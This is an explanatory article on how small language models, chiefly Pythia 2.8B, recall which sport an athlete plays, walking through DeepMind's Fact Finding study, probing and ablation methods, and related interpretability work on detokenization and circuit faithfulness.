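# How Small Language Models Recall Which Sport an Athlete Plays

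## What has to happen for a model to name an athlete's sport

Factual recall is a language model's ability to complete a statement with a fact that the statement does not contain. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", even a fairly small model continues with "basketball". The prompt doesn't mention basketball, so the link between the name and the sport must lie in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Factual recall has been one of the main test cases in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by tracing their internal computation. In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Fact Finding*, a five-part investigation of how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes. *Fact Finding* (the Pythia study) isolated the layers that look up the sport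 but could not explain how they do it.

### From the prompt to the answer

Pythia is a transformer, a type of network that reads text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word, that the model treats as one unit. " Michael" and " Jordan" are one token each, while rarer names break into several. The model first replaces every token with a vector, a list of 2,560 numbers in Pythia 2.8B, and then passes these vectors through a stack of 32 layers. Each layer has two parts, an attention part and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update as

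x(i, ℓ) = x(i, ℓ−1) + a(i, ℓ) + m(i, ℓ)

Here x(i, ℓ) is the vector at token position i after layer ℓ, a is what the attention part adds, and m is what the MLP part adds. Every layer adds to the vector, so the vector at each position is a running total, called the residual stream.

The attention part consists of attention heads. A head at one position assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and copies in a transformed mixture of their vectors. Only heads move information between positions, and they move it only forwards, so the position of " Jordan" can receive information from " Michael". The final name token is therefore the first position where information from the whole name can be combined.

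An MLP layer works on one position at a time and consists of neurons, roughly 10,000 in Pythia 2.8B. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the incoming vector and passes it through an activation function, which turns negative sums into zero or nearly zero. The neuron then multiplies its fixed output vector by the result and adds it to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token of the prompt, " of", into a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary.

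*Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) follows a shortened version of the prompt, "Michael Jordan plays", through an idealised transformer. An attention head carries the information "Michael" to the position of " Jordan". In an MLP layer at that position, one neuron has input weights that match "Michael" and "Jordan" together, so it activates strongly when both are present. Its output vector adds "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to the residual stream. Another head carries this information to the last token, where it raises the probability of "basketball". In the simplest case, a single weight from the "Michael Jordan" neuron to the "basketball player" output stores the fact.

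Beckmann gives each property its own neuron to keep the explanation readable, and notes that real models do not. He argues that the mechanism still works in real models because a weight matrix can link directions in the vector space as well as single neurons. This is a good defence of the output half of the mechanism, which is linear, but a weaker one of the input half, where the activation function acts on each neuron separately. If "Michael Jordan" is a pattern spread over hundreds of neurons, no single threshold accounts for its recognition.

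### Why the two names must be combined

The recognition step is the hard part because unrelated people share name tokens. Adam Smith, for example, shares a first name with Adam Driver and a surname with Will Smith. Neither " Michael" nor " Jordan" alone determines the sport, so the model has to compute a logical AND of the first name Michael and the surname Jordan.

A linear map cannot do this. Suppose that the vector at the final name token is simply the sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname, and that a linear function f turns this sum into a basketball score. The score of a full name is then the score of the first name plus the score of the surname. It follows, as the Pythia study points out, that

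f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

since both sides add up the same four parts. Jordan and Tim Duncan were both basketball players, and the other two names are invented recombinations. Say that Michael contributes 2 points, Jordan 2, Tim 1 and Duncan 3, and that a score of 4 counts as "basketball". Both real players reach 4. Tim Jordan gets 3, but Michael Duncan gets 5 and counts as a better basketball player than either of them. Other numbers do not help. The two invented names have the same average score as the two real ones, so at least one of them must score as high as the lower of the real players. If the recombined names happened to belong to two real baseball players, no linear score could sort the four people correctly.

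Stacking linear steps gives another linear step, so the AND needs a non-linear one, and the activation function of a neuron provides it. With the activation function ReLU, which outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise, the neuron

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

is an exact AND gate. For Michael Jordan the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. For Michael Smith or Keith Jordan it is 0, and for Tim Duncan it is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. Pythia's neurons use GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that can serve as an AND gate nearly as well.

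Using one neuron per person would be simple but wasteful. If one neuron covers several people, the four-name equation applies again, because the neuron's weighted sum is linear before the activation function. A neuron that responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan must therefore also respond to Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. A model that uses fewer neurons has to combine several neurons or layers, so that the outputs of some neurons cancel the errors of others.

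### The vocabulary and the tools

Superposition is the representation of more features than there are neurons or dimensions, by spreading each feature over many of them. A feature is any property of the input, such as "first name is Michael" or "plays baseball". A space of 2,560 dimensions has room for only 2,560 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The small overlaps between these directions do little harm as long as few features are present at once. Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things, but finding such neurons does not prove superposition or identify the features involved.

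Detokenization combines several tokens into a representation of the thing they name together. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues place it in the first stage of a model's processing, where the model converts fragments of text into more meaningful units. Evidence of detokenization can show that the model represents "Michael Jordan" as one thing by a certain layer, but not which computations produced that representation.

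Most of the evidence comes from three methods. The first is the linear probe, a linear classifier that reads a property, here the sport, from a model's internal vector. A researcher collects the vectors for many athletes at one layer, fits the classifier to some of them and tests it on the rest. A successful probe shows that the sport can be read linearly from the vectors, but this is only a correlation and can't show that the model uses that information.

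Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs and measures how much worse the model does. It can show that differences in the component's output between athletes matter for the answer, but the size of the damage is an uncertain guide to the component's role. The damage can understate that role because other components may compensate. Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* describes "backup" heads in GPT-2 small that become active only after researchers disable the main ones. The damage can also overstate the component's role. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a layer that always doubles the surname's vector. Ablating that layer may hurt later layers that depend on the doubling, even though the doubling layer doesn't look anything up. The result also depends on what replaces the output. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* notes that a component with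 a constant, non-zero output can look vital when that output is replaced with zero and irrelevant when it is replaced with the component's output on another input.

Path patching is a narrower method in which researchers run the model on two prompts, such as one about the basketball player Tim Duncan and one about the baseball player George Brett. They insert a component's output from the Brett run into the Duncan run, but only along the connection to one chosen later component. If the prediction moves from basketball towards baseball, that connection carried information about the sport. This can show that a connection has a causal effect on the tested prompts, but not what happens on other prompts or along untested connections. Kamoda and colleagues describe this dependence on selected inputs and components as a general weakness of the earlier work on detokenization.

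### The picture of recall in 2023

When the DeepMind team began, Geva and colleagues had given the most complete account of factual recall. They studied two older models, GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion), testing each on about 1,200 factual prompts that it completed correctly.

The first experiment tested when information reaches the last token by blocking that token's attention to the subject of the sentence, over a window of several neighbouring layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which state the relation ("plays the sport of"), cut it by 35 to 45%, and did so at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject.

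They then converted the vector at the subject's last token, the counterpart of " Jordan", into a ranking of vocabulary words and counted how many of the top 50 also occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For the football player Joe Montana, the top words at layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". To find where these words came from, they set either the MLP outputs or the attention outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at that position. In GPT-2, removing early MLP outputs lowered the share by about 88%, whereas removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%.

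The model still has to move the answer to the end of the prompt. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention part of at least one layer added a vector to the last token, and the top-ranked word for that vector was the model's answer. The MLP parts did this in 31.3% of prompts. The attention heads also raised the answer's rank rather than only copying it. Just before the transfer, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words readable from the subject's vector, and the heads moved it to first place.

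In this account, early MLP layers first add many attributes to the representation at the subject's last token. Information about the relation then moves to the end of the prompt, and later attention heads extract the attribute that matches the relation. The evidence for the first step is the least precise. Overlap with Wikipedia shows that related words are present, but not that a particular fact is, and Geva and colleagues concede that reading vectors as words is only an approximation, especially in early layers. They also did not look at individual neurons, so they left the AND unexplained.

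Later work supports this outline but finds differences between models. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two sites, early layers at the subject and middle-to-late layers at the last token, in all the text-only models it tested. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models and confirmed the importance of early MLP layers in GPT-style ones. In models built on Alibaba's Qwen, however, early attention contributed more than the MLP layers. Attention does not necessarily store the facts in those models, since it also has to combine the parts of a name before any lookup can start. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows how closely attention and MLP layers can depend on each other in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. It measures how much of the correct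 answer returns when researchers restore parts of a disrupted model. Restoring the first attention layer alone gave a score of 0.238, restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 alone gave 0.781, and restoring both gave 0.943.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) revise this account most sharply in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For 2,000 facts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they searched for a smallest set of layers that must process the subject before the model can answer. The set nearly always contained several layers, which fits the enrichment step. But a third of the sets in LLaMA and over three quarters of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer in between. For about 80% of the facts, a second, deeper set of layers also sufficed. They conclude that the common picture of facts stored in specific MLP layers is "simplistic and misleading".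 They leave open whether the models use the second set in normal operation or only when an experimenter forces them to.

### Why athletes

The DeepMind team wanted to understand a single case of superposition down to the neurons. They chose a narrow task because they thought understanding one case deeply would be more useful than a general survey. They used 1,500 athletes from only three sports (baseball, basketball and American football), which gave them hundreds of examples of each answer, enough to train probes and compute averages, whereas capital cities would have given them only one.

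An athlete's name also reveals little about their sport. Tim Duncan played basketball, but that doesn't help predict what George Brett played, so a model cannot replace memory with a rule. Google DeepMind's team calls the task close to, but not quite, pure memorisation. Some surnames point to one famous athlete, and a name's cultural origin may correlate with a sport. A linear probe on the summed name tokens, before any lookup, got the sport right about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among three sports. The model did far better on the same athletes, and explaining that difference requires an AND.

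Finally, the team expected facts about people to be stored in superposition. There are always more facts to learn, so training rewards a model for packing them tightly. These facts are also easy to pack because the model rarely has to look up two athletes at the same token. The task tests this expectation only indirectly. The five MLP layers that do the lookup contain about 50,000 neurons, more than thirty for every athlete in the sample, so any pressure to compress comes from everything else those layers store, which the team did not measure.

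## Finding the layers that look up the sport in Pythia 2.8B

Geva and colleagues traced the retrieval of facts to early MLP layers, but "early" could describe many of the 32 layers in Pythia 2.8B. To study how individual neurons look up a sport, researchers first need to know which layers to examine. Google DeepMind's team worked backward from the output. They found the components that write the sport at the last token of the prompt, then the position these components read it from, and finally the layers that put it there. At each step they removed what was unnecessary for the task and checked for how many athletes the reduced model still named the correct sport.

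### The athletes and the prompt

Every prompt had two lines. The first was always the same solved example, "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf", which makes these one-shot prompts. The second asked about one of the athletes, for example "Fact: Phil Simms plays the sport of", where the right answer is "football". The solved example made the model considerably better at the task. Without it, Pythia 2.8B gave substantial probability to "his" and "her", which are sensible continuations but not sports. The team chose golf because an example from baseball, basketball or American football might have biased the answers towards that sport. They suspect the example only raises the scores of all sports together and doesn't change the lookup.

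The team started with several thousand athletes from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They kept the 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Pythia 2.8B was the smallest model that could do the task for many athletes.

This filter probably lets in some lucky guesses, as the team concedes. Suppose the model has not learned the sport of 1,000 of the athletes and picks one of the three sports at random for each. A filter that only checks the top answer will keep the roughly 333 athletes it gets right. The 50% threshold reduces the problem, since a model that rates three sports about equally cannot give any of them more than half of its probability. Confident guesses can still get through, for example when a name merely resembles those of many baseball players. The full model also scores 100% by construction, because the filter keeps only athletes it gets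 right. The accuracies below therefore measure how much of that accuracy remains after each simplification, not Pythia's knowledge of sport.

### The heads that write the sport

The team started at the last token, " of". They used path patching to replace the output of one attention head or MLP layer at a time with its output for a randomly chosen athlete in a different sport, such as George Brett (baseball) for Tim Duncan (basketball). They patched only the component's direct connection to the unembedding, the matrix that converts the final vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. This measures the component's own contribution to the answer, excluding its effects through later components.

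The team measured the effect as a change in the logit difference

logit(basketball) − logit(baseball)

If a component raises both logits by 2, the difference between them stays the same. The measure therefore detects components that separate one sport from another but misses those that only make the model more likely to name some sport.

Only a small set of components had a noticeable effect. The most important attention head was L16H20, which is head 20 in layer 16 (both numbered from 0). The six strongest heads attended mostly from the last token to the final name token. Most of their remaining attention went to the marker that opens the text or to the line break between the two facts, where heads often attend when there is nothing for them to copy. Some heads also attended to words such as " plays" and " sport". Among these six, L19H24 mattered consistently only for baseball players, and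 L22H17 only for basketball players and some of the baseball players.

When its attention weights are fixed, a head only applies a linear map to the vectors it copies, so it cannot compute the AND of a first name and a surname. If the head's output favours the right sport, the vector at the final name token must already encode the sport linearly. Later MLP layers still process the heads' output, but the heads' direct contribution already favours the correct sport.

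To find out what the six heads read, the team took each component that writes to the final name token and patched its output only along the path through one of those heads. For the second to sixth strongest heads, a large part of the effect came from L16H20. Like every head, L16H20 operates at all token positions. At " Duncan" it attends mostly to " Duncan" itself, so it reads the sport there and writes it back to the same position. Heads in later layers then carry this output to the end of the prompt. L16H20 therefore affects the answer both by writing to the last token itself and through these later heads.

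L16H20 in turn depended mainly on the outputs of earlier MLP layers at the final name token, especially layers 8, 11 and 13. A few earlier attention heads also contributed, but they too attended from the final name token to itself. This narrowed the search to the final name token and the layers below 16.

### A probe made from the model's own weights

The team could now replace the whole upper part of the model with a simple calculation. Let x be the vector at the final name token. If L16H20 attends only to that token, its output is W x, where W is a fixed matrix that comes from the head's weights. The unembedding contains a vector u(s) for each sport s, and the logit of that sport is the dot product of u(s) with the final vector. Leaving aside a rescaling step that the model applies to its vectors, the head's contribution to each sport gives the score

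score(s) = u(s) · W (x − x̄)

where x̄ is the average of x. Subtracting the average removes any constant advantage for one sport. The calculation computes this score for " baseball", " basketball" and " football" and picks the highest.

This is a linear probe with three classes that needs no training. Only the average x̄ comes from the athletes' vectors, and the rest is weights the model already uses. When the team replaced everything from layer 16 onwards with this probe, accuracy fell from 100% to 98%, a loss of about 30 athletes. Accuracy fell partly because the probe always reads the final name token, whereas L16H20 sometimes attends to an earlier one, such as the second-to-last. The team conjectures that some long names identify the athlete before they end, for instance after four of five tokens, and that the lookup then happens at that earlier token.

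For much of the project, the team used an ordinary trained probe, which also reached good accuracy on new athletes by layer 6. Training a probe is quicker than tracing heads, but it risks overfitting. A vector in Pythia 2.8B has 2,560 numbers and the sample has only 1,500 athletes, so a linear classifier could probably sort its training athletes perfectly even if their sports were random. Only athletes left out of training can provide evidence. The probe from L16H20 avoids this problem and leaves all 1,500 athletes available for further tests. It also matches an operation the model performs, so its success is better evidence that the model uses the sport in this form.

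The team mentions that one could skip the path patching by building such a probe from every head in the model and keeping the most accurate one. They warn that this makes overfitting more likely. Luck alone is very unlikely to produce 98% accuracy on 1,500 athletes, so I think the greater risk is that a head can make a good probe without playing any part in the task.

L16H20 also extracts the sport when the prompt asks for something else. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) covers 106 prompts given to Pythia 2.8B about ten kinds of fact, including the sports of 15 athletes. Chughtai and colleagues divided each head's direct contribution to the answer by the tokens the head copied from, and called it a subject head if the subject's name supplied over ten times as much as the words that state the relation. L16H20, L21H9 and L22H17 are subject heads for sport. Given "Michael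 Jordan is from the country of", subject heads still add noticeably to the score of "basketball". Used as a probe, L16H20 yields "basketball" and "NBA" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" and "FIFA" for David Beckham, and no confident word for the physicist Stephen Hawking. L16H20 is therefore a convenient place to read the sport, but subject heads are only a small part of what produces the answer. Removing their direct contributions raised the loss on the sport prompts by 17%, where the loss is a penalty that grows as the probability of the right answer falls. Removing the direct contributions of other components raised it by 254% for the heads that mainly read the relation, 346% for the heads that read both subject and relation, and 483% for the MLP layers. These percentages are rough because they come from only 15 athletes. The relation heads and the MLP layers at the last token mostly raise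 the scores of many sports at once, which the logit difference between two sports would not register.

Other models may not have one dominant head of this kind. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes preliminary work on an 18-layer model in which many heads across several layers turn the sport at the name token into sport-related words.

### Where the sport becomes readable

The team applied the probe to the final name token after each earlier layer, subtracting that layer's average each time. The vector that reaches layer 16 is the vector after layer 6 plus everything the layers in between add. If those additions are replaced by their averages, subtracting the mean cancels them and leaves only the part from layer 6. Reading the sport after layer 6 is therefore equivalent to mean-ablating all later outputs at this position and then applying the probe, so the method does more than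 find correlations.

Accuracy rose to about 90% by layer 6 and was nearly flat from about layer 8. But at this stage, the layers up to 6 still had all their attention heads and the model still saw the full prompt, so either could have helped with the lookup.

The probe lost only a little accuracy when the model read an athlete's name alone, without the golf example or the word "Fact" as context.

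Attention was a more serious possibility, because the name is spread over several tokens and only attention can combine them. Attention heads might deliver parts of the name gradually while the MLP layers were already looking up the sport, or they might finish combining the tokens before the MLP layers began the lookup. Most heads from layer 2 onwards did not attend particularly to the earlier name tokens, which favoured the second possibility. To test it, the team replaced all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages, and accuracy fell only slightly. When they instead ablated the attention part of layer 0 or layer 1, the model could no longer recall the sports. Layers 0 and 1 therefore combine the tokens of the name, and the later layers can work on the result without further information from other positions.

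The separation is not perfect, because a surname's vector often carries some information about the sport before any layer has processed it. The team therefore claims only that much of the improvement over a guess based on that information comes after the tokens have been joined.

From layer 2 onwards, the averaged attention outputs are the same for every athlete, so only the MLP layers can add anything that distinguishes one athlete from another.

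The probe reached 85% accuracy after layer 6 when the input was the bare name and there was no attention from layer 2 onwards. It reached 94% when the MLP layers continued to layer 15. The probe on the summed name tokens had scored about 50%, so MLP layers 2 to 6 account for most of the gain. The full model gets all 1,500 athletes right, but the probe after layer 6 still misses about 225 of them.

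The team chose layer 6 as the end point partly for convenience. It says it could have chosen almost any layer from 4 to 15, because the reduced model's accuracy rose fairly continuously. The accuracy curve shows no sharp point where the lookup ends, though the gains began to shrink around layer 5. Five layers are few enough to study neuron by neuron and still contain most of the lookup.

### What the later MLP layers add

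These results appear to conflict. The sport is mostly readable by layer 6, yet the patching experiments showed that L16H20 depends heavily on MLP layers 8, 11 and 13. It is not obvious why layers after 6 matter so much if the answer is already there.

The team's explanation is that the later layers amplify an answer that earlier layers have found. Suppose that after layer 6 the probe gives Tim Duncan a score of 2 for basketball and 1 for each of the other sports. If the later layers raise the basketball score to 6, they contribute most of the final signal, so patching them will have a large effect. But accuracy depends only on which score is highest, and basketball was already first, so accuracy does not change. The team chose to measure accuracy because amplification makes the model more confident and lowers its loss, but doesn't by itself turn a wrong answer into a right one.

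The plateau from layer 8 onwards fits this explanation well, but the results without attention do so less well. Without attention, the MLP layers after layer 6 raised accuracy from 85% to 94%, a net gain of about 135 athletes. Simply amplifying the existing scores could not have raised accuracy.

The later layers may complete the lookup for some athletes. Alternatively, the sport of these athletes may already be present after layer 6, but in a form that the probe doesn't detect. The probe comes from a head in layer 16, and the layers in between may convert information into the directions that this head reads. The accuracy figures cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and the team presents amplification as a hypothesis. Hochman and colleagues found that a second, deeper set of layers often suffices for recall, which is another reason for caution, although they studied different models.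 The evidence supports the claim that most of the lookup happens by layer 6, but not that all of it does.

### The circuit as a benchmark

Other researchers have since used the sports circuit to test interpretability methods. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a particular task. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examined the sports circuit as one of its cases and released AutoCircuit, a software library for finding and testing circuits.

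A program needs an exact list of connections, which the DeepMind team had not provided. The auto_circuit documentation for *Sports players official* describes the choice of connections as "somewhat ambiguous" because the original work concentrated on probing. The library's version includes the attention heads of layers 0 and 1, L16H20, and five more heads that receive its output: L17H30, L19H24, L21H9, L22H15 and L22H17. It uses athletes with three-token names because these give more examples than two-token names. At the final name token, the code includes every MLP layer up to 15, although a comment in the code mentions layers 2 to 8. The benchmark circuit is therefore broader than the five-layer lookup, and a good score would not show that layers 2 to 6 are enough. A second version leaves out the heads that extract the sport and extends the MLP layers to the end of the model, so that users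 can repeat the probing experiments.

Miller and colleagues tested the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. They ran the model on a prompt about one athlete, such as the football player Phil Simms, and replaced the information on every connection outside the circuit. They tried both mean ablation and resample ablation, which takes the replacement from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, such as the baseball player Babe Ruth. They then checked which of the three sports received the highest score.

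The two methods gave very different results. With resample ablation, the circuit's accuracy was 0%, worse than random guessing, because this method adds evidence for a wrong answer. When Miller and colleagues ablated the entire model, mean ablation gave roughly the 33% accuracy expected from guessing, but resample ablation gave 0%, because all the remaining information came from an athlete in another sport.

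A useful circuit can still score zero. Suppose, for example, that the circuit adds 3 points to an athlete's sport and all other connections together add 4. With mean ablation, the circuit gives football 3 points for Phil Simms and the other connections favour no sport, so football wins. With resample ablation, the other connections give baseball 4 points, so baseball wins. If contributions add up in this way, the result means that the connections outside the circuit outweigh those inside it for practically every athlete tested, but the circuit may still carry information about the sport. A large contribution from outside the circuit would fit Chughtai and colleagues' finding that many components besides the subject heads contribute to the answer.

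Miller and colleagues do not think their result refutes the DeepMind team's hypothesis, because the team wanted to locate the lookup, not describe the full circuit. The tests also differ, since DeepMind's figures of 85% and 94% come from mean ablation and a probe at the final name token, while the faithfulness test follows the information to the model's output.

Results also depend on the method for the best-known circuit in a language model, which enables GPT-2 to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Its discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Miller and colleagues obtained scores above 100% and below 0% with other reasonable methods. For example, the score changed when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components, or all token positions instead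 of selected ones.

Miller and colleagues illustrate the problem with constant outputs using a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input, so that connection belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. They conclude that the choice of ablation helps define the task.

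Mean ablation tests whether the circuit can pick an athlete's sport when the rest of the model favours none, while resample ablation tests whether it can also override evidence for a wrong sport. The DeepMind team's claim about where the lookup happens only requires the circuit to pass the first test.

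## How the tokens of a name are joined into one representation

The lookup in MLP layers 2 to 6 starts from the vector at the final name token after layer 1, so that vector must already contain the whole name. If layers 0 and 1 only store the first and last names separately in this vector, the later MLP layers have to do all the work of detecting which first and last names occur together. If layers 0 and 1 already begin to recognise athletes, a study of layers 2 to 6 would miss part of the lookup.

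### Two table entries and a constant

In most transformers, the MLP part of a layer receives the vector after the attention part has added to it. Pythia runs the two in parallel, so both start from the vector that enters the layer, and the model then adds both outputs to it. The vector that enters layer 0 is just the token's embedding, its entry in the table that turns tokens into vectors. The output of MLP 0 at " Jordan" is therefore the same in every text, which in effect makes MLP 0 a second embedding table. Google DeepMind's team points out that one could calculate this output once for every token in the vocabulary and replace MLP 0 with the resulting table without changing the model's behavior.

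For a token t, let E(t) be its embedding and M(t) the output of MLP 0. When the model reads "Michael Jordan", the vector at " Jordan" starts as E(Jordan). MLP 0 adds M(Jordan) to it, and attention heads in layer 0 add a transformed copy of E(Michael). MLP 0 also adds M(Michael) to the vector at " Michael". The heads of layer 1 can therefore add transformed copies of both E(Michael) and M(Michael) to the vector at " Jordan". MLP 1 then adds its own output.

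The two names could interact at two points in this process instead of adding up. MLP 1 receives a vector that contains the surname and a copy of the first name, so it is the first MLP layer that could compute an AND of the two. The names could also interact through the attention weights, which depend on the tokens. " Jordan" may attend to " Michael" more strongly than " Smith" does, and a head is a linear map only when its attention weights are fixed.

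The team removed both. In the full model, replacing MLP 1's output at the final name token with its output for another athlete had little effect on the answer. In the reduced model, mean-ablating MLP 1 lowered accuracy from 85% to 81% after layer 6 and from 94% to 90% after layer 15. For names of exactly two tokens, the team also froze the attention patterns, which means that every head used its average attention weights for all athletes. This cost little accuracy beyond the loss from removing MLP 1. The vector that enters layer 2 is then a plain sum:

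x = F(Michael) + S(Jordan) + b

S(t) = E(t) + M(t)

F(t) = A₀ E(t) + A₁ (E(t) + M(t))

The matrices A₀ and A₁, which are the same for every athlete, describe how the heads in layers 0 and 1 transform the first name when they copy it. The constant b comes from the marker at the start of the text, which the heads also copy. F and S each depend on a single token, so both are lookup tables with one entry per token.

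The four percentage points lost when MLP 1 is ablated are about 60 of the 1,500 athletes. MLP 1 may begin the lookup for some of them, or it may change the vector in a way that later layers rely on. The ablation does not show which, so the claim that layers 0 and 1 only join the names is only a good approximation.

The team calls this operation concatenation, although the model adds the vectors. Adding works like concatenation if the two names occupy different parts of the space. Suppose first names used only the first two numbers of a four-number vector and surnames only the last two. Then (3, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 2, 5) = (3, 1, 2, 5), and both names could be read off the sum. F and S have a similar effect in Pythia, giving "Duncan" one vector as a first name and a different one as a surname. Without such a difference, the sum would not preserve the order of the tokens. In *On the Representations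 of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) averaged the plain embeddings of a name's tokens and prompted a model to write out the name from this average. In one case, the model wrote "YALIT" instead of "ITALY".

### The effective model

These simplifications complete the effective model, the reduced version of Pythia 2.8B that Google DeepMind's team went on to study. The effective model adds the two table entries and the constant, passes the sum through MLP layers 2 to 6, and reads the sport with the linear probe. The team reports 86% accuracy on two-token names, so the effective model still fails on about one in seven athletes whose sport the full model names correctly. The 81% above also includes athletes with longer names, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

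However, the effective model's input is completely known. A researcher can calculate the vector for any pair of names, including an invented one such as Michael Duncan, by adding two table entries. Because this vector is a sum, the argument about the four recombined names applies, so no linear probe can compute the AND from it. Any recognition of full names in the effective model must therefore happen in the five MLP layers.

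The team suspects that a similar sum, with a separate table for each position, could describe names of three or more tokens, but did not test this.

### The name without the prompt

The words " plays the sport of" come after the name, so they cannot affect the vector at " Jordan". The golf example comes before the name, though, and could prompt the model to look up sports. The probe lost little accuracy when Google DeepMind's team gave the model only the opening marker, the first name and the surname, which shows that the lookup does not depend on this example. The model therefore looks up Tim Duncan's sport when it reads his name, even if nothing else in the text concerns sport.

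The team kept the opening marker because models often give the first token of a text an extremely large vector and process it unusually. If the text were only "George Brett", this would distort " George". Pythia was not trained with a dedicated opening marker, but its training data used the same token to separate documents, so the token appeared there before the start of new texts.

The bare-name test supports the multi-token embedding hypothesis. A common word such as " France" may have its own entry in the embedding table, but "Michael Jordan" does not. The hypothesis is that early layers make up for this by producing a vector at the last token of the name, from which the person's known attributes can be read linearly. This extrapolates from one attribute of athletes in three sports, and the team only conjectures that models recall other kinds of facts in a similar way.

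### How far back the early layers reach

The team also noticed that adding other words before a name, such as "Mr" before "Michael Jordan", did not substantially change the vector. This suggested a stronger hypothesis, that roughly the first 10 to 20% of layers (the first three to six in Pythia 2.8B) specialise in local processing, and that the model brings in text from more than about ten tokens back only in later layers. The stronger hypothesis covers all tokens, not just the ends of names as the multi-token embedding hypothesis does. It also implies that early layers do little non-local processing, such as detecting the language of a text.

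Google DeepMind's team tested it on arbitrary passages from the Pile, the text collection on which EleutherAI trained Pythia. They recorded the vector at a token after the model had read the whole passage, cut the passage to its last 1, 5 or 10 tokens, and recorded the vector at the same token again. They then compared the two at each layer:

similarity = cos(x_full − μ, x_cut − μ)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Subtracting μ, the average vector over all tokens, removes a large common part that would make even unrelated vectors look similar.

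With only the last five tokens, similarity was clearly higher in the early layers, falling gradually over about the first ten and then levelling off, with a small rise in the final layer. Even in the early layers it was below 1, and using ten tokens usually did not bring it close to 1. The team suggests squaring the cosine to interpret these values. If a vector held 100 independent pieces of information, a cosine of 0.9 would mean that about 81 were the same with and without the earlier text. The team calls this result a "soft specialisation" because early layers depend mostly, but not exclusively, on nearby tokens.

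Nearby tokens must affect the vector from the start, because even after layer 0, five tokens gave a much higher similarity than the current token alone. This is evidence against a simpler explanation, that the current token dominates the vector and each layer changes it only slightly. If that were true, cutting the text would make little difference in early layers, whatever those layers did.

These figures are medians, and some tokens had much lower similarities. Even after layer 0 and with ten tokens of context, similarity was substantially lower for full stops, commas and line breaks, and noticeably lower for common words such as "the" and "which". It was extremely high for other words and word fragments, which include most name tokens. The result for common words is partly circular, because the team chose the 23 words on its list by looking for tokens with unusually low similarity. There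 are still plausible reasons for a difference. A fragment of a long word means little until the model has combined it with its neighbours, while the model can start gathering information about the whole clause as soon as it reaches a comma. Attention heads also attend to some full stops and line breaks by default, and cutting the text may change which ones.

A reader objected in the comments that the graph does not support the team's claim. If similarity with ten tokens of context falls mainly in the early layers, the reader argued, then text from more than ten tokens back must enter mainly in those layers. The curves for shorter contexts fall in the same place, so the graph is not evidence that some layers handle near text and others distant text. A team member replied that five and ten tokens are both short distances, usually within one sentence. The hypothesis was that early layers rarely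 attend to text 100 tokens back, and roughly parallel curves are consistent with that. The reader answered that the team should then have tested longer contexts, and suggested measuring directly how far back each head attends.

The objection is strong. Before layer 0, the vectors from the full and the shortened text are identical, so their similarity starts at 1 and would be high in early layers even if every layer read equally far back. The layers where similarity falls are more informative than how high it is, and it falls over the first ten layers. The comparison between one and five tokens shows that nearby text matters early, but not that distant text arrives late. The bare-name test separately supports the multi-token embedding hypothesis, so the hypothesis does not depend on distant text arriving late.

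### Detokenization in other models

Months before the Pythia study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reported signs of detokenization in the same family of models. The team searched for neurons that respond to a compound such as "social security" but not to other pairs containing one of its words, and for 21 compounds they found many that made this distinction almost perfectly. But on a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Adding the activations of three neurons separated "social security" nearly perfectly from all other word combinations in the data. The example neurons for all 21 compounds were in layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B, close to where the lookup of athletes begins in Pythia 2.8B. These results are correlations and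 do not show how information from the two words reaches the same position.

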